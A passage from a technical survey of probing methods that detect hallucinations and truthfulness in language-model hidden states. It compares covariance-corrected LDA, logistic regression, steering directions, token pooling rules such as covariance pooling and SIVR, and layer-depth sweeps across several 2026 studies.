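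In the four-statement example from the previous section, every state differs from its class mean by either (3, 3) or (−3, −3), so the states within each class vary along (1, 1) but not along (1, −1). Their covariance matrix has a 9 in all four positions and therefore has no inverse. Adding a positive constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal makes it invertible. With $\lambda=1$, the probe direction is proportional to (10, −9). Unlike the plain mean difference, this direction ranks both true statements above both false ones. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the direction approaches (1, −1), which logistic regression also finds.

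This remedy is a form of shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a simpler matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha\tau I$$

Here $\tau$ is the average variance per entry and $I$ is the identity matrix. At $\alpha=0$ the probe is plain LDA, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the mean difference.

Shrinkage also helps when the inverse exists but is unreliable. Bhandari and colleagues illustrate this with a classical result about random matrices. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 20,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions will still range from about 0.37 to 1.94. With 1.2 million examples, the range narrows to 0.90 to 1.10. LDA divides by these estimates, so the more it underestimates a direction's variance, the more it overweights that direction.

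Too much shrinkage discards real information. In the two-feature example, where the covariance is known exactly, $\alpha=0.5$ lowers the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.86. The Ledoit–Wolf method sets $\alpha$ without trying different values on held-out data. It divides an estimate of the sampling error in $\hat\Sigma$ by the squared distance between $\hat\Sigma$ and its target, and caps the result at 1. With plenty of data, the sampling error is small and $\alpha$ falls towards zero.

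### How much the correction adds

In August 2026, Lee and colleagues measured what the mean difference captures and misses. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their data were the TruthfulQA answers, 20,000 dialogue replies from HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial, all in paired examples. They probed the best layer for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

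In five-fold cross-validation, each TruthfulQA training set has about 3,300 answers, fewer than the 3,584 to 4,096 entries in these models' hidden states, so plain LDA has no solution. FaithDial leaves about 4,700 training replies, barely more than the number of entries. By the random-matrix formula, with 4,096 entries and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from 0.004 to 3.7. A covariance-adjusted probe practically needs shrinkage on data of this size.

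| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |
| Mean difference alone | 0.834 |
| Mean difference and four other directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |

Lee and colleagues label the mean-difference score "Fisher" in their tables, although it includes no covariance correction. LDA with shrinkage closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and penalized logistic regression. They conclude that the signal looks complex largely because the covariance matrix is hard to estimate.

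That conclusion is a reasonable argument against elaborate probes, but Lee and colleagues' title, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, is easy to misread. LDA and logistic regression score answers along a single direction, as the mean difference does, but they do much better because they choose a different direction. Since both methods are linear, the remaining gap of 0.032 between LDA and penalized logistic regression is not evidence of a non-linear signal. Lee and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from non-Gaussian hidden states or from the way the penalty favours useful features. Their tests reject a Gaussian shape in all nine combinations, but with thousands of examples such tests detect even small departures.

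A badly estimated covariance can make a probe much worse. When Lee and colleagues whitened the hidden states before fitting penalized logistic regression, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. Whitening enlarges the directions with the least estimated variance, and with so little data, many of those directions are mostly noise.

They also checked whether correct and hallucinated answers spread by similar amounts. On TruthfulQA, the 20 largest variances of the two classes correlated at between 0.96 and 0.98. This is consistent with LDA's assumption that the classes share a covariance, but it doesn't confirm it, because two classes can have equal variances in different directions.

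### What removing the mean difference can show

To remove the mean difference, Lee and colleagues subtract from each hidden state its component along $\delta$, which they estimate from the training data alone. They treat the resulting fall to 0.499 as direct evidence that the mean difference is necessary for the signal.

In the two-feature example, removing the direction (1, 1) leaves only $t=h_1-h_2$. The mean of $t$ is the same in both classes, so a probe trained on $t$ alone has an AUROC of 0.5. But the best probe depends heavily on $t$ because it uses $t$ to cancel noise, which accounts for the whole rise in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.93.

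The same collapse would occur on almost any dataset, because removing the mean difference makes the class means equal. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that when the class means are equal, the best linear predictor gives every example the same output, a result that Marks and Tegmark restate. An AUROC near 0.5 confirms that Lee and colleagues removed the mean difference properly, but it provides little information about the signal.

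Chance accuracy from a linear probe after one direction is removed does not show that the signal has one dimension. Suppose true statements lie near (0, 0), one kind of false statement lies near (2, 0), and another equally common kind lies near (0, 2). The false statements average about (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, $t$, which is close to 0 for true statements and close to 2 or −2 for false ones. A linear probe on $t$ is at chance, but a non-linear probe that uses the distance of $t$ from zero separates the classes almost perfectly. Training a neural network on the reduced hidden states would therefore be a more informative test than training logistic regression on them.

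Adding directions back is also more informative than removing one. Lee and colleagues use partial least squares, which starts from the mean difference, and report an AUROC of 0.834 for the mean difference alone, 0.910 for two directions and 0.941 for five. A linear probe therefore needs more than one direction, but a few directions contain most of the information it can use.

### Whether a neural network finds more

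If the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is flat, a neural network should have no advantage over a good linear probe. Lee and colleagues tested this with a network of 256 units. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of penalized logistic regression's in all nine combinations.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, also found that the linear probe and the network performed almost equally well, this time on instruction-tuned models from the same three families. The models were quantized to store each weight in only four bits, so that they fit on a consumer graphics card. Aiersilan tested three models on four datasets: TruthfulQA, a question-answering part of HaluEval, Wikipedia-based claims from FEVER, and a synthetic set about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The AUROCs of the linear probe and the network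 differed by at most 0.010 in all twelve cases, and by at most 0.005 in ten.

In November 2026, Bhandari and colleagues reported the opposite. On three small models, a network with three hidden layers beat LDA's AUROC by 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. They tested Lee and colleagues' argument by varying the amount of data. Going from 20,000 examples to the full 1.2 million raised LDA's AUROC by 0.054 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.033 on Qwen2.5-3B. This closed 41% and 25% of the gap to the network, so poor covariance estimates account for part of the difference.

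Bhandari and colleagues shrink the covariance estimate towards a diagonal matrix, which keeps each feature's variance and drops all correlations. The weight on the diagonal matrix is $\alpha$. With the full data, there were 280 to 600 examples per dimension, and the Ledoit–Wolf formula set $\alpha$ below 0.0001. Choosing $\alpha$ on validation data instead changed the test AUROC by at most 0.010. The correlations were still essential, since using only the diagonal matrix ($\alpha = 1$) lowered validation AUROC from between 0.61 and 0.77 to between 0.52 and 0.65.

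The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Lee and colleagues | Aiersilan | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | supplied | supplied | the model's own |
| Model size (parameters) | 7–8 billion | 7–8 billion, quantized | 2–3 billion |
| Training examples | 3,300–16,000 | about 280 | 640,000–1.2 million |
| Linear probe | logistic regression | logistic regression | LDA |
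| Its AUROC | 0.94–0.96 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Network's advantage | at most 0.002 | at most 0.010 | 0.05–0.10 |

Aiersilan's tie between the linear probe and the network is weak evidence that the boundary is flat. With about 280 training examples, a network has little chance of learning a curved one. Each test set has about 80 items, so a single AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. On the HaluEval and synthetic sets, both probes are so close to perfect that their AUROCs could not differ by much. But at the usual cut-off of 0.5, the network classified 98% to 99% of the synthetic items correctly and the linear probe 91% to 96%. Since both probes ranked the items almost perfectly, this gap comes from where their scores fall relative to the cut-off.

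The tie in Lee and colleagues' experiment is more convincing, but it applies to supplied answers. In a pilot with 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean difference from paired examples had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than chance. It was also nearly perpendicular to the mean difference from the generated answers. A linear boundary between supplied answers therefore doesn't guarantee a linear boundary between a model's own right and wrong answers.

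Bhandari and colleagues' task may favour a small network over a linear probe. They add the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and the probe predicts whether that word fits. A hidden state might have one feature that is 1 when the answer is correct and another that is 1 when the added word is "True". The word then fits at (1, 1) and (0, 0) but not at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, training a linear probe gives no improvement over a constant prediction. A small network can separate the classes by computing XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1.

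In this imagined case, the model represents correctness along a straight direction, and the linear probe still fails. The probe can succeed only to the extent that the language model has already combined the two features into one. Bhandari and colleagues raise this possibility but don't resolve it. Comparing LDA with a network on plain correct-or-incorrect labels, using all the data, would help settle it. They fit LDA to such labels, but for two of their three models they used only 20,000 examples, too few to rule out poor covariance estimates.

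Model size could also matter, since Marks and Tegmark found that linear truth probes transferred better in larger models. A linear probe with a good penalty appears to be enough for supplied answers in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For a model's own answers, networks outperformed linear probes in the one setting where Bhandari and colleagues compared them, but the cause is uncertain.

### The best direction for detection and for steering

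Researchers also use these directions to steer a model, by adding one to its hidden states to change what it writes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for detecting truth is also the best for steering. Marks and Tegmark had compared two separate directions, the mean difference and the one from logistic regression. Sadeghi and Becker examined a whole family between LDA and the mean difference:

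$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

This is shrinkage again. Increasing $\lambda$ moves the probe from the full covariance correction toward the mean difference. At $\lambda=\tau$, the estimated covariance and the identity matrix get equal weight, as with $\alpha=0.5$ above. With fewer examples than dimensions, no value of $\lambda$ gives LDA exactly. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the probe's direction approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the variation within the classes, like (1, −1) in the four-statement example.

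The experiments tested 13 values of $\lambda$, from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, and the mean difference itself on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the directions were computed from 2,944 TruthfulQA answers and tested on the answers to other questions. The same procedure was repeated for sentiment with positive and negative Yelp reviews.

To measure how well each direction steered the model, they added it to the hidden states and recorded how much the log-probability of the true answer rose relative to that of the most likely false answer. Adding a larger multiple of a direction has more effect but also disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated text. To compare the directions fairly, they scaled each one so that it changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

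Detection worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.98 across both concepts. The mean difference had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89, so the covariance correction matters as much here as it did for Lee and colleagues. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ from 10 to 316 times $\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had 21% of the mean difference's steering effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

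Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths, with six directions at each. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best range for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the best range for detection. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference hardly changed the answers. The two ranges did not overlap in 55 of the 60 combinations. The combinations share three models and two datasets, so the results are far from independent.

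The exact direction that steers best is less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the same shortened reviews they used as steering prompts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The separation between detection and steering remained in all six combinations of model and concept.

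The two-feature example suggests why the roles differ. The LDA direction (0.25, 4) is good for detection because it gives very little weight to the noisy first feature. But when an answer goes from incorrect to correct, the hidden state changes along the mean difference, (1, 1). A push along the LDA direction moves the hidden state only 75% as far in that direction as a push of the same length along the mean difference. In the three models, the corresponding figure for $\lambda=\tau$ was between 25% and 46%.

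Sadeghi and Becker tested this explanation by assuming that only the component of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the model's answers. The directions at $\lambda=\tau$ also disturb neutral text less, which allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. From these two factors, they predicted that for truthfulness the directions would have 38% of the mean difference's effect in Llama and 33% in Qwen and Gemma. The measured values were 21% in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker attribute Gemma's higher value to a large component of its mean difference that helps with neither detection nor steering.

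## Covariance pooling: reading how features occur together across tokens

The linear probes described so far use one hidden state, usually the last token's. But a 50-token answer has 50 hidden states at every layer, and signs of an error may be spread over several of them. A probe needs an input of fixed size, so a researcher who wants to use all 50 has to combine them into one vector or matrix, which is called pooling. Most pooling rules keep some kind of average, and covariance pooling also records which features are strong at the same token.

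### Last-token, mean, max and attention pooling

Let $h_1,\dots,h_N$ be the hidden states of a text's $N$ tokens at one layer, each with $D$ entries. The two simplest rules are

$$\phi_{\text{last}}=h_N,\qquad \phi_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i$$

The last hidden state can draw on the whole text, but Sarfati and colleagues point out that the model has already compressed and filtered the information that reaches that state. Pooling may recover information that no single state retains.

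With a linear probe, scoring the average hidden state gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores:

$$w\cdot\phi_{\text{mean}}+b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the tokens first, which lets researchers colour each token by its score and see where the signal comes from. The formula also shows the weakness of averaging. If a wrong name lowers its token's score by 5 in a 50-token answer, the whole answer's score falls by only 0.1.

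Max pooling avoids this dilution. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes the largest value of each entry across tokens separately, so the pooled vector can combine entries from different tokens. Another version scores every token and keeps the highest score.

Attention pooling learns how much weight each token should get:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}},\qquad \phi_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i h_i$$

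The vector $q$ has $D$ learned entries. If they are all zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is mean pooling. The research group EleutherAI adds a learned preference for earlier or later positions, and a strong enough preference for later ones results in last-token pooling. EleutherAI also allows several sets of weights, called heads.

Attention pooling therefore includes mean pooling and last-token pooling as special cases, but that doesn't guarantee a better probe. EleutherAI compared all three on two small Gemma models, using text-classification tasks rather than factuality. Mean pooling beat last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention pooling mostly came close to the better of the two. On the second collection, it was not clearly better than last-token pooling, even with eight heads.

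### What an average loses

Suppose a hidden state has two features. The first is 1 at tokens that give a name, and the second is 1 at tokens where the model's uncertainty was high. One text has the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), so uncertainty was high at the name. Another has (1, 0) and (0, 1), so uncertainty was low at the name and high at another word. The first text is more likely to contain a factual error, but both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so any probe that uses only the mean gives them the same score. Taking the maximum of each entry doesn't separate them, since it gives (1, 1) for both.

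The difference shows up in the second moment, which averages the products of features. If $X$ is the table with one hidden state per row, the second moment is

$$C=\frac{1}{N}X^\top X=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i h_i^\top$$

For the two texts this gives

$$C_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entry is the product of the two features, averaged over the two tokens. It is 0.5 when the features occur together at one token and 0 when they never occur together.

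Dooms, Wang and Pearce introduced covariance pooling in April 2026 in *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, published by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. They use a biological version of this example. Some proteins bind to an RNA molecule only if a certain sequence is exactly on an unpaired loop. An average over the molecule shows that the sequence and a loop are both present, but not whether the sequence is on the loop.

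Attention pooling can also distinguish the two texts. With $q=(1,1)$, the tokens of the first text get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the pooled vector is (0.88, 0.88). The tokens of the second text get equal weights, so its pooled vector is (0.5, 0.5). If the language model has already computed a third feature for "unsure about a name", mean pooling preserves that feature and a linear probe can use it. Covariance pooling is most useful for combinations that the model represents only as separate features.

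### How the probe works

Like the within-class covariance matrix, the second moment has millions of distinct entries. Dooms, Wang and Pearce reduce it with two learned matrices, $L$ and $R$, each with $D$ rows and $k$ columns:

$$M=\frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top(XR)$$

Each column of $L$ or $R$ works like the weights of a linear probe and gives one number per token. The entry $M_{ab}$ is the product of the $a$-th number from $L$ and the $b$-th number from $R$, averaged over tokens. In the two-feature example, $k=1$ is enough to distinguish the texts. If $L$ picks out the first feature and $R$ the second, $M$ is a single number, 0.5 for the first text and 0 for the second.

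With learned weights $W_{ab}$ and a constant $c$, the linear readout is

$$s=\sum_{a,b}W_{ab}M_{ab}+c$$

Training adjusts $L$, $R$, $W$ and $c$ together, usually to minimize the same cross-entropy as in logistic regression. Because the score multiplies learned parameters together, the loss can have more than one local minimum, and the result may depend on the random initialization. A researcher with few labels can instead train $L$ and $R$ without labels, by making $LMR^\top$ match the full second moment as closely as possible, and then fit only the readout to labelled examples.

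Although the readout is linear in $M$, the probe as a whole is not linear in the hidden states. Substituting the definition of $M$ into the score gives

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i^\top A\,h_i+c,\qquad A=LWR^\top$$

The probe therefore computes a quadratic form for each token, a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries, and averages it over the text. The matrix $A$ has rank at most $k$, which limits how many independent combinations of entries the probe can use. Doubling every hidden state multiplies the first part of the score by four, and reversing the sign of every hidden state leaves the score unchanged. A linear probe behaves this way only if all its weights are zero.

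Any such quadratic form is also a weighted sum of squares. The product of two features, for instance, is

$$h_1h_2=\tfrac14(h_1+h_2)^2-\tfrac14(h_1-h_2)^2$$

In general, the probe takes up to $2k$ linear scores of each token, squares them, and adds them up with positive or negative weights.

The formula never multiplies a feature of one token by a feature of another, so the probe detects two features as a pair only if they are strong at the same token. If a name at token 3 conflicts with a date at token 17, the probe can detect the conflict only if the language model's attention has already combined information about both in one hidden state. The probe is also unaffected by token order, because shuffling the rows of $X$ leaves $M$ unchanged.

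### Why it can act partly as a linear probe

Computing a true covariance requires subtracting each text's mean first. Goodfire reports that doing this brought no improvement, and notes that "second-order pooling" would be a more precise name for the method.

If the features' means are not subtracted before multiplying, the probe can also read the average of a single feature. Suppose one feature equals 10 at every token of every text, and another is 1 or −1 depending on whether the token is consistent with a true statement. Their product is 10 or −10, so its average over the tokens is ten times the average of the second feature. A linear probe with mean pooling can compute the same score.

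The same thing happens in many dimensions. Write each hidden state as $h_i=m+x_i$, where $m$ is the same for all tokens and texts. Then

$$h_i^\top A\,h_i=m^\top A\,m+m^\top(A+A^\top)x_i+x_i^\top A\,x_i$$

The first term is a constant, the second is linear in $x_i$, and only the third involves products of features that vary. If $m$ is much larger than the $x_i$, the linear term can easily dominate. A covariance-pooling probe may therefore outperform a last-token probe mainly because it averages over tokens, rather than because it captures how features occur together. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the covariance-pooling probe with a linear probe on the mean and with a version that subtracts each text's mean.

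### The number of parameters

Sarfati and colleagues use $k=64$ in their forecasting study. With that value and hidden states of 4,096 entries, $L$ and $R$ have 262,144 entries each, and the readout adds 4,096 weights and one constant.

| Probe | Learned numbers |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the last token or the mean | 4,097 |
| Linear, with one-head attention pooling | 8,193 |
| Covariance pooling, $k=64$ | 528,385 |
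| SAPLMA, on the last token | about 1.09 million |

The covariance-pooling probe has about 129 times as many parameters as a linear probe, nearly all of them in $L$ and $R$. With $k=8$, it would have 65,601. The probe is slightly less flexible than its parameter count suggests, because $L$ could absorb the readout weights without changing the scores the probe can produce. But with half a million parameters, it can still fit chance patterns in a few thousand labelled answers much more easily than a linear probe can. Goodfire acknowledges that mean pooling protects well against overfitting and is often a strong baseline for this reason.

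### Results from genomics and deception detection

The original tests compared covariance pooling with mean pooling on NTv3, a model trained on DNA. One task was to predict the average signal of 39 genomic tracks, measurements of activity along the genome. Covariance pooling raised R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, by 52.9%. The other task was to predict which of 763 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, apply to a gene. For this task, $L$ and $R$ were trained without labels, and covariance pooling raised the AUC (also called AUROC) by 8.4%.

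These results don't bear directly on factuality. A gene can be many thousands of tokens long, while an answer to a trivia question may have only five. Biology also gives good reason to expect that combinations of features at one position matter. The first figure is a relative gain, so it could describe a rise in R² from 0.10 to 0.153 or from 0.50 to 0.76. Goodfire describes the experiments as small-scale checks of the approach.

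Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* used a covariance-pooling probe on another DNA model, Evo 2, to predict which genetic variants cause disease. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants. The paper compares it with other variant predictors, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of pooling.

A later design brings the method closer to truthfulness. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that a language model believes to be false. This target differs from factuality, since a model can sincerely state something false. Their covariance probe, which they adapted from unpublished Goodfire code, changes the original in several ways:

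- It joins the hidden states from six layers at each token before reducing them to 64 features, so it can respond to combinations across layers.
- It subtracts the text's mean before computing the covariance, and feeds a separately learned mean to the readout. Linear and second-order information thus reach the readout by different routes.
- It uses one projection on both sides, which makes the covariance matrix symmetric.
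- It shrinks the matrix a tenth of the way towards a multiple of the identity. A text with fewer than 65 tokens would otherwise leave some directions of the 64-by-64 matrix with no variance at all.
- It takes the matrix square root, so a direction with 100 times the variance of another counts only ten times as much.

This probe has 3.18 million parameters for hidden states with 4,096 entries. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on 152,980 transcripts processed by Qwen3.5-397B and tested it on 5,000 others of the same kinds. Its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.925 for linear probes and 0.956 for small neural networks.

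The gap is large, but several differences besides covariance could explain it. The linear probes and the networks each read one layer at one token, and their figures are averages over six layers tested separately. The covariance probe reads all six layers and every token of the last exchange. The linear probes were also still improving at the highest learning rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the six networks together have 6.29 million parameters, about twice as many as the covariance probe. A small transformer that reads the same layers and tokens did about as well as the covariance probe, with an AUROC of 0.998, which suggests that access to more hidden states accounts for much of the gain.

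### When a simpler rule is enough

Averaging loses important information only if texts with similar means differ in other ways. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens. For a pair of texts, they compute

$$(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two means and $d_\Sigma$ the distance between the two covariances, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The measure is high when the means are close and the covariances are far apart. For the two-token texts above it is 0.5.

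They applied it to 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. The average was 0.396 for BERT, an older language model, but only 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT trained further to represent whole texts for tasks such as search. Such training lowered the average in seven of the eight models they tested. It appears to do this by drawing each text's hidden states closer together, so that their mean describes them all fairly well. Models with lower values also tended to do better on a standard set of 41 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.678 across 12 models.

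This helps explain why averaging works so well in search, but the result may not extend to factuality probes. The models with low values were trained using their averaged vectors, which rewards putting useful information into the mean. A model that generates text learns to predict the next token from each hidden state separately, so its training doesn't reward this. Hara and colleagues did not test such models.

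Sadeghi and Becker compared pooling rules on truthfulness in the three models they used to study detection and steering. They computed separate covariance-adjusted directions for last-token and mean pooling. For max pooling, they applied the last-token direction to every token and kept the highest score. They pooled only the answer tokens.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, last token | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
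| Change with mean pooling | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Change with max pooling | −0.051 | −0.092 | −0.101 |

Mean pooling reduced performance only slightly, and in Qwen the drop could be due to chance. For review sentiment, mean pooling did slightly better in all three models, though not significantly. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review. TruthfulQA answers are short, and the last token has already drawn on all the earlier ones, so averaging adds little.

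*Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that last-token pooling outperformed mean pooling at every layer of three models. In the largest, LLaMA 3-8B, the best AUROC was 0.898 with last-token pooling and 0.862 with mean pooling.

Max pooling's poor result is more simply explained by the direction it was applied to than by the pooling rule. A direction that separates true from false at the last token can give high scores to earlier tokens for unrelated reasons, and the maximum selects those scores. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) instead trains the classifier with max pooling. Max pooling then beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of 0.015 to 0.021 in AUROC. On the longer answers of the LongFact++ dataset, max pooling scored 0.783 and mean pooling 0.759 with an 8-billion-parameter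 model, but both scored 0.739 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

The last token is therefore a hard baseline to beat for short answers, and the case for pooling is stronger when a text is long or only a few of its tokens contain the error. Sadeghi and Becker did not test covariance pooling or attention pooling, which could each use combinations that their three rules miss.

### SIVR: covariance across layers, read in token order

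All of these pooling rules except last-token pooling and attention with a position preference ignore token order. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the order and uses covariance in another sense. Its method, SIVR (Sequential Internal Variance Representation), measures how much a single token's hidden state varies from layer to layer, which is meant to reflect the model's uncertainty.

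Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each token has 33 vectors, counting the embedding. SIVR computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ for token $t$ and summarizes it as

$$v_t=\log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I)=\sum_j\log\lambda_j$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one of the matrix's main directions, plus a small constant $\alpha$. The 33 vectors can vary in at most 32 directions, and $\alpha$ keeps the logarithm finite in the others. Srey and colleagues compute the determinant from a 33-by-33 matrix instead of the full 4,096-by-4,096 one.

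The determinant measures the volume of the cloud of vectors but not its shape. Variances of 4 and 0.25 give the same result as variances of 1 and 1. SIVR therefore adds a measure of how much the vectors differ in direction, the circular variance:

$$c_t=1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{33}\sum_{\ell=0}^{32}\frac{h_t^{\ell}}{\lVert h_t^{\ell}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

$c_t$ is 0 if all the vectors point the same way, and 0.29 if there are just two vectors at right angles. A third number is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

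SIVR combines these three numbers with the hidden states, reduced to ten dimensions, and a small transformer processes the sequence from the first token to the last. Srey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal (it is the capital of Cape Verde). The determinant settles after the first few tokens and then jumps at "Portugal", a pattern that averaging would obscure.

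In tests on twelve datasets of questions and statements with Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, SIVR had an average AUROC of 0.795. The best competing method, TAD, which uses attention weights and token probabilities, averaged 0.764, and SAPLMA averaged 0.749. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of wrong answers, SIVR also flagged 57% of the correct ones, which is better than TAD's 65% but still too many false alarms for most uses.

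Performance varied widely by dataset. Each model had its highest AUROC of the seven question sets on TriviaQA, between 0.873 and 0.895. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, AUROC ranged from 0.509 to 0.641. The TriviaQA labels come from word overlap, which is an unreliable measure. Each test set also has only 200 answers, so an AUROC near 0.89 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The average over twelve datasets is more reliable than any single result.

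An experiment on Ministral-8B with different sets of inputs shows how much the covariance determinant contributes.

| Inputs to the sequence classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Determinant and circular variance | 0.713 |
| The same, with entropy | 0.763 |
| Full hidden states | 0.755 |
| Hidden states reduced to ten dimensions | 0.747 |
| All SIVR inputs | 0.781 |

Three numbers per token, entropy and two measures of spread, do about as well as the full hidden states. But adding entropy accounts for 0.050 of that performance, and entropy comes from the model's output probabilities, not from covariance. The experiment didn't test entropy alone, so the separate contribution of the two measures of spread is unclear.

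The three numbers have a clearer advantage when the training and test data come from different datasets. In that case, the average AUROC on Ministral-8B was 0.494 with hidden states, no better than chance, and 0.606 with the three numbers. The complete SIVR method scored 0.587, so adding the hidden states back lowered the score slightly. Srey and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain much more task-specific information, which a classifier can easily overfit.

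SIVR is also fast. On TriviaQA it took 0.26 seconds per answer, compared with 0.25 for SAPLMA and 3.5 to 5.2 for two methods that generate several answers. One typical failure is missing an error confined to one decisive word in an otherwise fluent answer, although the Praia example is an error of this kind. Another is flagging correct answers that contain rare names or technical terms.

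## How accuracy changes with layer depth

Choosing a better layer can help as much as choosing a better probe. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, penalized logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.918 at the last layer and 0.952 at the best one. Replacing shrinkage LDA with penalized logistic regression gave about the same gain. The best layer is usually near the middle of the network, but it varies with the model, the target and the token.

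### The layer sweep

Researchers look for the best layer with a layer sweep. One pass of a text through the model produces the hidden states of every layer, so a researcher can store them all and train a separate probe on each layer, keeping the texts, labels, token and type of probe the same. Plotting the probes' AUROC against relative depth gives a curve for the model. Lee and colleagues could score every layer of a model with 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

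Sadeghi and Becker tested covariance-adjusted probes at ten depths in three models. One set of probes used the last token of a supplied TruthfulQA answer to predict whether the answer was true. Another set used the last token of a PopQA question, before the model had answered, to predict whether at least one of the model's six attempts would be correct. Eight of the ten depths are shown here.

| Relative depth | True answer: Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Answerable question: Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
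|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.650 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.918 | 0.885 |
| 0.38 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.933 |
| 0.50 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| 0.63 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
| 0.75 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
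| 0.88 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.915 |

For true answers, AUROC rises steeply with depth, peaks at a relative depth of 0.44 to 0.50, and then falls slowly. At a relative depth of 0.875, it is still within 0.023 of the peak. The curve is smooth because the hidden states of neighbouring layers share most of their content.

Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of 0.44 for their main experiments before running the sweep. AUROC at that depth, averaged over truthfulness, answerability and review sentiment, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

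Aiersilan found a similar rise without training a probe, by dividing the distance between the average true and false hidden states by the spread within each class. This ratio grows through the early layers and levels off about where probes do best. The accuracy curve therefore reflects changes in the hidden states, not just how well a probe trained at each layer.

### Where the peak falls in different studies

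Three other studies have layer curves that fit this pattern less well.

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one logistic regression per layer to detect whether a prompt contained false information. In six Llama and Qwen models, accuracy improved with depth and often exceeded 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

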